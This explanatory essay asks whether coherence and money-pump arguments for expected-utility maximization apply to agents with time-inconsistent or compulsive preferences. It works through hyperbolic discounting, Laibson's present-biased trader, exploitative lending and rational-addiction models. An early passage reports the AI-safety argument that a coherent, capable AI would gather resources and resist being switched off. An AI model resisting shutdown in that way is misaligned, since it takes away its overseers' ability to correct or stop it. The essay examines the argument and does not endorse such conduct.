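# Do coherence arguments apply to agents with time-inconsistent or compulsive drives?

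## The coherence argument and what it assumes about time

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent must maximize expected utility or else lose things it values. An agent that maximizes expected utility acts as if it scored each possible outcome by how good it is, weighted each score by the outcome's probability, and picked the action with the highest total. Since the late 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have used coherence arguments to predict the behavior of machines that nobody has built yet, reasoning that a very capable machine would not keep losing things it values.

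People seem to be counterexamples to coherence arguments. A smoker pays a clinic to keep cigarettes out of reach, a student puts off the same essay every evening, and a gambler asks a casino to ban him. Economists call many such agents time-inconsistent because their ranking of future options changes as the options get closer, even though they have learned nothing new. Other agents act compulsively, which here means that they act against their own evaluation at that moment. Whether a coherence argument applies to either kind of agent depends on its assumptions about time and about the link between preferring and acting, which are usually left unstated.

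### The argument in three steps

A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, half of ten less half of four. Expected utility works in the same way, with utilities (numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome) in place of pounds. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the value of an act *a* as

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s_a)

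where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in each state, and U(s_a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. The machine need not carry out this sum anywhere inside itself. Bales, a philosopher, asks only whether it will behave as if it did, since that is enough for prediction.

The argument then runs:

1. There are theorems by which any agent that does not fit the expected-utility pattern is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
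2. Sufficiently capable agents do not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will behave as expected-utility maximizers.

A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot on taxis and end up back where they started. The rides amount to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. A Dutch book is much the same, but usually consists of bets instead of trades.

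People who use the argument usually also infer that an expected-utility maximizer will be goal-directed, meaning that across varied situations it will reliably choose whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. They conclude that it will therefore gather resources and resist being switched off. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar link, as a pressure on agents toward goal-directed behavior.

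### Four axioms and a corrupt dean

The exact content of "fits the expected-utility pattern" comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences match the ranking by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

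- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This excludes a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B in the agent's eyes, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds at any other probability short of certainty.
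- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B above C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the odds of A are good enough, and loses to B when they are bad enough.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a book that takes the axioms in turn, opens with a story about why anyone's preferences should obey them. In 1955, a scholar has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A) but would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) because it pays so much more. The scholar prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, because B is more prestigious for only a little less money, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean will swap contracts for a $20 bribe. The scholar pays to go from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The dean can then start again.

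A scholar who knew the whole series of offers in advance could avoid the loss. Suppose only the last swap carries a fee, and write A− for contract A less that fee. Suppose also that the fee is small enough that the scholar still prefers A− to B and C to A−. At the last offer, the scholar would trade B for A−. Accepting the middle offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it means keeping C, so the scholar refuses. The scholar thus makes only the first swap, which is free, and ends up with C.

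Gustafsson's repair is to collect the fee at the start. The dean first offers A− permanently. If the scholar declines, the dean offers B permanently, and if the scholar declines that too, the dean offers a free choice between C and the original A. Reasoning backward, the scholar would choose C over A at the last step, and would therefore accept B at the second, since B beats C. The opening choice is thus between A− and B, and the scholar prefers A−. The scholar has paid, with full foresight, for a contract they could have kept for free by declining every offer.

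Gustafsson assumes that the scholar has the same cyclic preferences from before the dean's first offer through the last one. This assumption matters a great deal for agents whose preferences change over time, though it seems minor in a case about professorships.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose objections to the argument Bales discusses, compared the results its defenders cite with what the argument needs them to show.

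| Result | What follows from it | Connection with dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | None |
| Savage's theorem | The same kind of match, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | None |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another match between axioms and expected utility | None |
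| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | None, and preferences do not enter |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept a set of surely losing bets exactly when its beliefs, or its way of updating them, break the rules of probability | Direct, but for beliefs only |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all circumstances | Direct, but only for an agent with complete and transitive preferences |

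Most of the items on the list have nothing to do with losses. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest, but it yields an expected-utility maximizer only if we first assume completeness and transitivity, which are half of what the coherence argument was meant to establish.

Defenders can answer part of this criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the best-known popular statement of the argument. In a review posted beneath it, John Wentworth complains that critics keep attacking the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky never mentions. Wentworth thinks the theorems that matter are the Complete Class Theorem, Savage's theorem and others like them. That is a fair reading of Yudkowsky, but it does not justify assuming completeness. Another commenter adds that the Complete Class Theorem seems to assume probabilities from the outset, and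 so cannot justify them. One can prove that an agent has no cycle of strict preferences if no closed loop of swaps can extract money from it, but this smaller result falls short of establishing all four axioms.

Without a theorem, the argument has to rest on a money pump for each axiom, each with its own premises. Gustafsson offers pumps for completeness (which critics contest), transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the second bar. They would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of dying, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller figure. That may be odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because the penny buys a lower risk of death. Bales concludes that the first step of the argument, taken literally, is false or at least unsupported,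 and suggests that one might keep continuity as a modeling convenience, which seems the right way to treat it.

No theorem could settle the premise that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, because it is about engineering and selection. The argument for it is that developers, under market competition, and AI systems themselves will work to make AI competent, and that exploitability is a form of incompetence. Bales grants that this work would make AI less exploitable but doubts that it would remove exploitability entirely. Immunity to a swindle is worth nothing if nobody attempts it, and people who want to take advantage of an agent mostly use lies, threats or better information, which the axioms don't protect against. Effort spent on making preferences coherent could instead go into, say, understanding the stock market better. Full conformity to the axioms is also impractical, because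 choosing by expected utility over finely described states of the world is computationally intractable.

One of Bales's examples is a democracy in which one government prefers policy X to Y, its successor prefers Y to Z, and the next prefers Z to X. A patient adversary could in principle profit from this sequence, but democracies survive in a competitive world. Bales settles on a weaker premise, that capable AI will come closer to unexploitable behavior than it otherwise would, especially in situations that arise often. The democracy also differs from the scholar's case because each government may rank the policies consistently, and the inconsistency appears only when one combines the preferences of governments that held power at different times.

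### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Individuals can behave like a succession of governments too, most simply through discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. The standard form in economics is exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ, between zero and one, for every period of delay, so a reward t periods away has weight δ^t. Suppose the agent must choose between X one day from now and Y two days from now. Today it favors X if δX > δ²Y. Tomorrow, when X is available immediately and Y is a day away, it favors X if X > δY. These conditions are equivalent, so the agent's preference doesn't change between today and tomorrow.

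Paul Samuelson, who introduced this formula in 1937, himself stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that it follows neither from rationality nor from how people behave, and that economists chose it because it is easy to work with. Under almost any other way of discounting, an agent can make a plan and later prefer to abandon it simply because time has passed. The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at short delays and gentle at long ones. In its simplest form, a reward t days away has weight 1/(1+t).

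In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, such an agent chooses on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. The table compares their figures with those for an exponential discounter that halves a reward's value for each day of delay.

| Agent and day of judgment | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, on Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic, on Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 |
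| Exponential (δ = 1/2), on Monday | 8 | 7.5 | 16 |
| Exponential (δ = 1/2), on Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 |

The two agents differ only in how much they value the 30 on Monday. For both, the first day of delay halves a payment's value. A second day halves it again for the exponential agent, but lowers the hyperbolic agent's weight only from 1/2 to 1/3. For the hyperbolic agent, the extra day's wait for the 30 therefore takes away a third of its value when judged on Monday, but half when judged on Tuesday. Greater patience alone would not produce this reversal, since an exponential agent with δ at 0.6 would prefer the 30 on both days, at 10.8 against 9.6 on Monday and 18 against 16 on Tuesday.

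The hyperbolic agent's response depends on whether it foresees its own later choices. Economists call an agent sophisticated if it does and naive if it does not. On Monday the naive agent expects to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a naive person who every day sincerely plans to play video games today and clean a messy room tomorrow. A sophisticated person may clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is not clean by tomorrow night. The promise is a commitment device, a way for an agent to restrict or penalize its own later choices. In the 16-or-30 case, a sophisticated agent would pay up to 2 on Monday for such a device, because on Monday it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 it would otherwise take at 8. If no device is for sale, it has to plan on not getting the 30.

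### Two orderly rankings that disagree

Unlike the scholar and the dean, the hyperbolic agent has coherent preferences on any given day. On Monday it values a payment of x due in t days at x/(1+t), and it can rank gambles over dated payments by the average of these values. Any such ranking is a ranking by expected utility, so it satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. On Tuesday the agent does the same with t counted from Tuesday, and the axioms hold again. Miller and Yampolskiy make a narrower version of this point. They find no conflict between time inconsistency and economists' ordinary definition of rationality, which requires preferences to be transitive, reflexive and complete.

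So the four axioms constrain what an agent prefers at one time. The hyperbolic agent satisfies them at each time, but its preferences at different times conflict. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences". Two people are not irrational just because they disagree about when to take the money, and on this picture the same is true of Monday's self and Tuesday's self.

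One weakness of the comparison is that the two selves share the same money. A trader could charge a naive agent a small fee on Monday to exchange its claim on the 16 for a claim on the 30, and another small fee on Tuesday to exchange it back. The agent ends with the 16 less two fees, and both selves would rather have had the 16 without the fees, so the strategy is dominated. But this fault differs from the one the dean's scheme revealed. The scholar's ranking contained a cycle at every moment, and foresight didn't help against the repaired scheme. The discounter's ranking has no cycle at any moment, and a sophisticated discounter, knowing on Monday that it would trade back on Tuesday, declines to trade.

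Condemning the reversal itself requires an added premise, that an agent's ranking of dated options should stay the same as the dates approach unless the agent learns something new. Many people find this premise attractive, but it is not one of the axioms and does not follow from any of the results in Thornley's survey. A reader who takes Kahneman's picture literally can reject it without contradiction. A weaker premise might be enough for predicting behavior, as opposed to judging it, namely that a capable agent will foresee its reversals and arrange to prevent them. Monday's agent has a motive to do this, worth up to 2 in the example, but whether it also has the means depends on its circumstances and can't be derived from the axioms.

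Compulsion is a different kind of failure. Suppose that on Tuesday an agent still values 30 tomorrow above 16 today, and knows that it does, but takes the 16 anyway. Its preferences are coherent on both Monday and Tuesday, and they do not change between the two days. The agent fails to act on its preferences, and the four axioms do not cover that failure. Gustafsson discusses a related case, in which agents try to escape money pumps by sticking to a plan that they would later prefer to drop. He replies with a separate norm about action, that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. On his account, an agent's preferences already take in everything it cares about, so the plan gives it no further reason to act. He has stubborn planners in mind, but the same norm counts against compulsive acts.

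Much here depends on what "preference" means. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, because his purpose is to predict machines. On that reading, an agent that takes the 16 prefers the 16, so compulsion is no longer a separate category. The compulsive agent and the hyperbolic one both place a binding order for the 30 on Monday if they can and take the 16 if they can't, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart. But they need different remedies. Discounting every day of delay at the same rate would end the hyperbolic agent's reversals, but it would do nothing for the compulsive agent, whose rankings already agree from one day to the next.

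### Whether any behavior could count against the argument

A more general problem arises because we can choose how to describe an agent's preferences, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, built an objection on it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the objection in two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that a system may maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

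The first of these premises has a one-line proof, though it sounds too strong. If we assign utility 1 to each action the agent takes in the circumstances in which it takes it, and 0 to every other action, the agent maximizes utility perfectly. The same is true of a robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers. Bales shows how this method can explain away a money pump. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences look cyclic if the outcomes are undated. But perhaps the agent prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Those preferences violate no axiom. In the same way, we can make the hyperbolic discounter consistent by saying that it prefers to order the 30 on Mondays and take the 16 on Tuesdays.

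Gustafsson blocks the move with a rule that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule is useful for philosophers asking what rationality requires, but less useful for forecasting the behavior of a machine, which may care about things that it is not rational to care about. Bales concludes that "maximizes expected utility" has predictive content only once we restrict the utility functions and probabilities the agent might have, and that this restriction has to come from knowledge about real systems.

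In the comments on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth called the claim that all behavior can be rationalized as utility maximization "wildly misleading". Shah agreed that it is misleading in isolation, but he saw no way to explain without it that coherence is not enough without further assumptions. Wentworth accepted this and said they were basically aligned, but he still thought the claim had led many readers to believe that coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

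Wentworth and Lorell (2024) supply one such assumption in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. At each time step, the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and the agent cares only about the state at the final time. Suppose that every state is reachable from every other in one step, and that a policy of always staying put is optimal. An agent that starts in state 1 stays there, though it could have moved to state 2, so state 1 must be at least as good as state 2. An agent that starts in state 2 also stays there, so state 2 must be at least as good as state 1. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so the policy can be optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case any policy is optimal.

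The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state at any earlier time is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest such value. If a policy sometimes picks one final state over another and sometimes the reverse, with both within reach each time, it can be optimal only if the two have equal value. These equalities chain together, so the policies that are optimal only when every final state has the same value are exactly those whose reversals link all the final states to one another. The proof doesn't involve trades or adversaries, so the objection that nobody will be money-pumped in real life doesn't apply to it.

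The result depends on the assumption that rewards arrive only at the end. Wentworth and Lorell say that if rewards at earlier steps can be chosen freely, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. They conclude that an incoherent system can still count as a utility maximizer, but only for short-range aims close to its own actions, and that coherence begins to constrain behavior when an agent steers toward something distant. They also note that their toy model has no uncertainty and that the proof fails if the agent cannot see which state it is in. A critic in the comments objects that assuming values over final states assumes much of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove, and that one still needs an argument that a superintelligence would have such values. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it had them, which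 is plausible for such planners but does not show that a given system will be one.

In this setting, only the money the hyperbolic discounter has on Wednesday night counts. On Monday it picks a binding 30 on Wednesday over a binding 16 on Tuesday. On Tuesday, free to choose again, it picks the 16. No values fit both choices unless having 30 is worth exactly as much as having 16, so the theorem does exclude some behavior. But a discounter also cares when money arrives, and the toy setting gives payments along the way zero value. If we let the agent have any fixed values over dated payments, the two choices would still conflict, because a single fixed ranking cannot put 30 on Wednesday both above and below 16 on Tuesday. In both versions, the choices conflict only if one set of values has to fit choices made on different days. A defender of the discounter disputes that an agent must have the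 same values every day.

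## A present-biased trader and the market that protects it

Whether an agent loses by changing its ranking of options from day to day depends partly on whom it trades with. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives a simple example in which the same trader loses to a monopolist but breaks even in a competitive market. He was examining economists' version of the coherence argument, on which people with unusual tastes would accept trades that impoverish them. On this argument, either these people go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy, or their tastes must be rare, since such trades seem rare.

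### Two offers from a monopolist

The trader lives for three days and owns 3 units of consumption for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, or (3, 2, 1) for short. Consuming c units in a day gives it a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm, so an extra unit is worth less the more it already has. It counts the current day in full and every later day at half, which is a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting. If we treat the trader on each day as a separate self, the selves rank streams of consumption by these sums:

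- Self 1: ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- Self 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- Self 3: ln c₃

Self 1 gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but self 2 gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3. The trader is naive, so on day 1 it expects to keep weighting the last two days equally.

If a unit costs the same on every day, the best way to spend a fixed total under logarithmic utility is in proportion to the weights. For self 1 that means 2 : 1 : 1, so (3, 2, 1) has too much on day 2 and too little on day 3. An arbitrageur, a dealer who profits by swapping one stream for another, can correct the balance and keep something back. The cheapest stream that self 1 ranks level with (3, 2, 1) has the form (2x, x, x), where

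ln 2x + ln x = ln 3 + ½ ln 2

which makes x about 1.46. The arbitrageur offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), and the trader accepts, perhaps after a crumb extra to break the tie. It has swapped 6 units for 5.83.

On day 2 the trader holds 1.46 for each remaining day, but now wants twice as much on day 2 as on day 3. The arbitrageur offers (1.84, 0.92), the smallest pair in that ratio that self 2 finds as good as its holdings, and keeps another 0.16. Over the three days the trader consumes (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), less than its original endowment on every day.

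| Stream | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment (3, 2, 1) | 1.445 | 0.693 | 0 |
| After the day 1 trade (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | 1.445 | 0.564 | 0.376 |
| After the day 2 trade (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | 1.330 | 0.564 | −0.086 |

Neither self makes a trade that it ranks as a loss. But self 1's trade lowers self 2's score, and self 2's trade lowers the scores of self 1 and self 3. Laibson notes that this pattern of trades is the only equilibrium if we model it as a game between the naive trader and a sequence of monopolists, each making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

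### Foresight and competition

A sophisticated trader with the same preferences would refuse the day 1 offer. It foresees that it would exchange (1.46, 1.46) for (1.84, 0.92) the next day, so it scores the offer at 1.330, against 1.445 for keeping what it has. The arbitrageur can't profit from any other offer either. Whatever the trader holds on the morning of day 2, it will finish with twice as much on day 2 as on day 3, so self 1 sees every offer as a stream of the form (c₁, 2c, c). The cheapest such stream that self 1 ranks level with (3, 2, 1) is (3, 2, 1) itself, which the trader already has.

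Competition protects the naive trader too. An arbitrageur who offers 5.83 units for 6 loses the trader to one who offers 5.9, and the bidding continues until the trader gets the full 6. On day 1 the trader swaps its endowment for (3, 1.5, 1.5), its favorite way of dividing 6 units. On day 2 it changes its mind and swaps the remaining (1.5, 1.5) for (2, 1), which returns it to its original (3, 2, 1).

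Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this result for competitive economies whose consumers have time-separable preferences, meaning that the utility of a stream is a sum of separate terms, one for each day. In such an economy, no consumer makes a sequence of trades that strictly reduces their endowment, whatever they believe about their own future behavior. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, note that the result also assumes consumers correctly expect future prices. The intuition is that at common, known prices, every swap exchanges things of equal market value. A stream with less on every day has a lower market value, so a trader can't end up with it through such swaps without throwing something away.

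Trading costs weaken this protection. In an earlier version of the theorem paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that such costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own behavior. If each swap in the round trip from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and back uses up a little of what the trader owns, the naive trader ends with (3, 2, 1) less two fees, even when no dealer makes a profit. The sophisticated trader foresees that she would reverse the first swap, so she doesn't make it.

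Time separability matters as well. Selden and Wei adapt a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv in which self 1 cares only about consumption on day 3, while self 2 has the utility

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Self 2 treats consumption on days 1 and 2 as a partial substitute for consumption on day 3. Over a range of wealth, a richer self 2 therefore buys more for day 2 and less for day 3. Self 1 can raise day 3 consumption by leaving self 2 poorer, but consuming the surplus on day 1 works badly because it also reduces self 2's demand for day 3 consumption. For some endowments and prices, self 1 does best by giving wealth away. This agent is sophisticated and faces competitive prices, yet it ends with a consumption stream worth less than its endowment. Still, self 1 gives up the wealth on purpose, and gets more of the one thing it cares about than if it had kept it.

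Selden and Wei offer another condition that can replace time separability. They call a plan effectively consistent if, at all prices and incomes, the naive and sophisticated versions of the agent consume the same amounts, and a single unchanging utility function would have led to the same choices. Laibson's trader qualifies, because it spends half its wealth on day 1 whether or not it foresees what self 2 will do with the rest. Putting its weights into Selden and Wei's formula gives

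Û = ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

and an agent that maximizes Û with 6 units to spend also chooses (3, 2, 1). The match is delicate, since it disappears if we replace the logarithm with other standard utility functions. But some preferences that are not time-separable also qualify, and for economies in which everyone's preferences take one of two such forms, Selden and Wei prove that an equilibrium without Dutch books exists.

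So in a competitive market, an observer who sees only what the present-biased trader consumes could mistake it for an ordinary utility maximizer with fixed weights. A monopolist could tell the two apart with its first offer. An agent that really ranked streams by Û would turn that offer down, because it would score the offer at 1.445 and its own endowment at 1.561.

### Competing lenders who lock borrowers in

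Laibson and Yariv's consumers can trade at market prices every day, but a loan contract often ties a borrower to one lender. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, studied lenders who compete for a borrower in period 0 but face no rivals once the borrower has signed. The borrower repays part of the loan in period 1 and the rest in period 2. In period 1, the borrower discounts the burden of the later repayment more than they had expected to.

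The winning contract contains two repayment plans. The borrower signs because of the first, which is cheap and requires early repayment, but ends up using the second, which costs more and allows delay. Lenders break even, so nobody has profited by pumping the borrower. But the borrower underestimates the cost of credit and borrows too much, which hurts its later selves as well. Even a slight overestimate of its self-control produces a large loss, because the borrower must pay a large penalty to depart from the early plan. A sophisticated borrower gets the contract that is best by its own period 0 standards.

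The lock-in matters a good deal. If borrowers could refinance in period 1 on a competitive market without a fee, they would never repay more than they expected in this three-period model. Over a longer horizon, they might keep putting off the switch or refinance into another loan of the same type. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka add in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* that competition may not even eliminate profits. Firms could return what they earn from hidden fees to customers through better opening terms, but better terms also attract people who avoid the fees, so firms limit how much they offer.

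These lenders may not be exploiting inconsistency. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) derive similar contracts for a borrower with time-consistent preferences whose patience varies at random and who overestimates how often it will be patient. The fully naive present-biased borrower is a limiting case, where the borrower is certain it will be patient. Some penalties for early consumption remain even when the borrower's forecasts are correct, but then a regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders could not make the borrower better off. This suggests that the avoidable harm comes from the false forecast.

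Forecasts can also improve with effort. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, model consumers who can become sophisticated through mental effort, and who do so when staying naive would be worse for them. A monopolist therefore offers a less harsh contract than it otherwise would, because a harsher one would lead more of its customers to become sophisticated. Competing firms cannot do this, because naive customers find a gentler contract less attractive and would go to a rival. In this model, competition always helps consumers if the share who are naive is fixed. But if consumers can learn, competition may deepen the exploitation of those who remain naive, and the extra effort of learning can leave consumers worse off overall.

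### Free trade that leaves every self worse off

Sophisticated traders can also lose without facing a monopolist or holding a false belief. If Laibson's sophisticated trader starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) and trades freely at equal prices, it ends up with (3, 2, 1).

| Stream | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment (2.5, 2, 1.5) | 1.466 | 0.896 | 0.405 |
| After free trade (3, 2, 1) | 1.445 | 0.693 | 0 |

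Every self ranks the result below the endowment, but self 1 trades anyway because it cannot keep the endowment as it stands. If self 1 consumes 2.5 on day 1, self 2 will inherit claims worth 3.5 and turn them into (2.33, 1.17), an outcome self 1 scores at 1.417. Self 1 does better by consuming 3 units on day 1, which is its best choice given how self 2 will divide the rest. Self 2 then splits the remaining 3 units into 2 and 1.

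A naive trader ends up with the same outcome, but on day 1 it expects to do better. It plans to consume (3, 1.5, 1.5), which it scores at 1.504, higher than its endowment. Self 2's trade then eliminates this improvement.

Nobody has pumped either trader. The total is still 6 units, and half a unit has moved from day 3 to day 1. If we take the agent to care about the amount consumed on each day, the endowment does not dominate the result, because (3, 2, 1) has more on day 1. The endowment does dominate if we go by the rankings of the three selves, but self 1 could have secured it only by stopping self 2 from trading, for instance with a binding contract, and in the example it has no way to do that.

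### Whether anyone was exploited

A defender of the discounter can say that successive selves are different agents. Self 1 and self 2 disagree about days 2 and 3, as two people might, and a dealer who buys from one person and sells to another has exploited neither. The philosopher David Christensen and others hold a related view about beliefs. They think a set of bets that guarantees a loss over time is more like a disagreement between peers than a contradiction in one mind. Miller (2022) discusses this view in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* and thinks the distinction fails, because simultaneous losing bets, losing bets over time and peer disagreements all require the same kind of uncorrected fault.

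Treating the trader as three separate agents doesn't make the loss disappear. A dealer who buys from one stranger and sells to another normally leaves both at least as well off by their own judgment. But by Laibson's numbers, the monopolist leaves all three selves worse off than when they started, and all three also lose in the free-trade example.

The objection keeps some force as a defense of each self's rationality. When self 1 and self 2 trade freely, neither makes a mistake. They are much like fishing crews, which can exhaust a shared stock even though each crew does the best it can given what the others do. With the monopolist, self 1 wrongly predicts what self 2 will want, but none of the four axioms forbids a false prediction.

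In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that a logically competent agent is open to exploitation only if it decides piecemeal, considering each offer separately instead of choosing once among whole sequences of responses. A trader that considered both of the monopolist's offers together on day 1 would never pick "accept both", because "refuse both" gives it more on every day. But self 2 has to stick to that choice, and the agent may not have enough self-control to ensure this. Rabinowicz therefore reads money-pump arguments as conditional advice that an agent should satisfy the constraints if it is going to decide piecemeal. He also argues that foresight alone does not protect piecemeal deciders in general. It failed the scholar with cyclic preferences in the repaired version of the dean's scheme, but it is enough for Laibson's trader, whose selves each have an orderly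 ranking.

Whether we count the trader as one agent or several matters less for predicting its behavior, because its selves share one stock of wealth. Anyone who designs the trader, or selects among traders by results, sees the total.

### What a sure loss requires

The first premise of the coherence argument was that agents outside the expected-utility pattern are liable to pursue dominated strategies. If we extend the pattern to require the same ranking every day, Laibson's trader falls outside it, but this alone does not make it lose anything. With time-separable preferences, a sure loss also requires the trader to mispredict its own behavior and either face trading costs or deal with someone who has market power. With these conditions added, the premise is still useful, since naive agents and monopolists both exist, but it covers far fewer agents.

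It also changes what we should expect the trader to learn from such losses. The trader can stop the pump by learning to predict itself, which is what Balzer and Young's consumers pay for, but its preferences would still reverse. A capable agent might therefore stay time-inconsistent indefinitely without anyone pumping it. It would still have a reason to interfere with its own later choices, because foresight did not help the trader that went from (2.5, 2, 1.5) to (3, 2, 1).

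## The smoker: a consistent planner or someone who wants to be stopped

A present-biased trader who foresees its own trades can escape a money pump and still have a reason to restrict its later choices. Smokers are a good group in which to look for this combination. Many say they want to stop, buy cigarettes anyway, and sometimes make bets they will lose if they smoke. Economists have modeled such a person as a planner with one consistent plan, as a series of selves who disagree, and as someone with a single stable preference who finds it unpleasant to have cigarettes within reach. The three models can fit much of the same behavior, but they differ on whether taking the cigarettes away would make the smoker better off.

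### A plan that includes addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and maximize utility from stable preferences. In their model, past smoking builds up a stock S, which grows with current smoking c and wears off at a constant rate d:

rate of change of S = c − dS

The smoker's utility at each moment depends on c, on S and on her consumption y of everything else. She chooses her whole path of consumption to maximize

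∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

subject to what she can afford over her lifetime. The number σ is her rate of impatience. It is constant, so this is exponential discounting in continuous time, and her plans stay consistent.

The stock of past smoking has two effects. It lowers the satisfaction she gets from any given amount of smoking, which is tolerance, and it makes one more cigarette more appealing, which is reinforcement. A planner knows this and adds the future harm of each cigarette to its price in the shop. A larger stock therefore pulls her in both directions, because the next cigarette appeals more but the harm from adding to the stock is also greater. If the appeal grows faster than the harm, smoking more today leads her to smoke more later. Becker and Murphy call this adjacent complementarity, and they define a potentially addictive good by it. With quadratic utility, the condition is

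(σ + 2d) · a > b

where a measures how much a larger stock raises the appeal of one more cigarette, and b measures how quickly each further unit of stock becomes more harmful. Impatient people meet the condition more easily because they give the later harm less weight.

A two-day example with invented numbers shows what planning ahead means here. Day 1 is stressful, and a cigarette that day brings the smoker pleasure worth 6 at a price of 3. Day 2 is ordinary. If she did not smoke on day 1, a cigarette on day 2 would bring her only 2, so she would not pay 3 for it. If she did smoke, she wakes up with a cough and a craving that cost her 8, and a cigarette brings relief worth 9. With no discounting, her options are worth:

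- Smoking on both days: (6 − 3) + (−8 + 9 − 3) = 1
- Smoking on day 1 only: (6 − 3) − 8 = −5
- Smoking on day 2 only: 2 − 3 = −1
- Never smoking: 0

So she smokes on both days. If the government announces on day 1 that the price will rise to 5 on day 2, smoking on both days is worth −1, and she doesn't start, even though the day 1 price hasn't changed. If the rise came as a surprise on day 2, she would pay it, since the relief is worth 9 to her by then. A myopic smoker, who ignores day 2, smokes on day 1 in either case.

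The example also shows why a planner might quit abruptly. Her best plan jumps from two cigarettes to none when the day 2 price passes 4, and she doesn't prefer to smoke on day 1 alone at any price. Becker and Murphy find a similar jump in the full model when complementarity is strong. The best plan is to keep smoking heavily if the stock is just above a critical level, and to stop if it is just below. Someone who ends a strong addiction therefore goes "cold turkey," accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, and the model produces this without assuming weakness of will. It also explains how a temporary event can have permanent effects. A soldier under stress may build up enough of a stock to keep using a drug after coming home, even though he would never have started in peacetime.

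Becker and Murphy give little weight to addicts' claims that they want to quit but can't, comparing them to single people's claims that they want to marry but are unable to. In their view, an addict will quit once she finds a method that makes the long-term benefits exceed the short-term drawbacks, and she may try a clinic, chewing gum and jogging before she finds one. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, often because of the divorce or death that led to the addiction, but say they would be "even more unhappy" without the drug.

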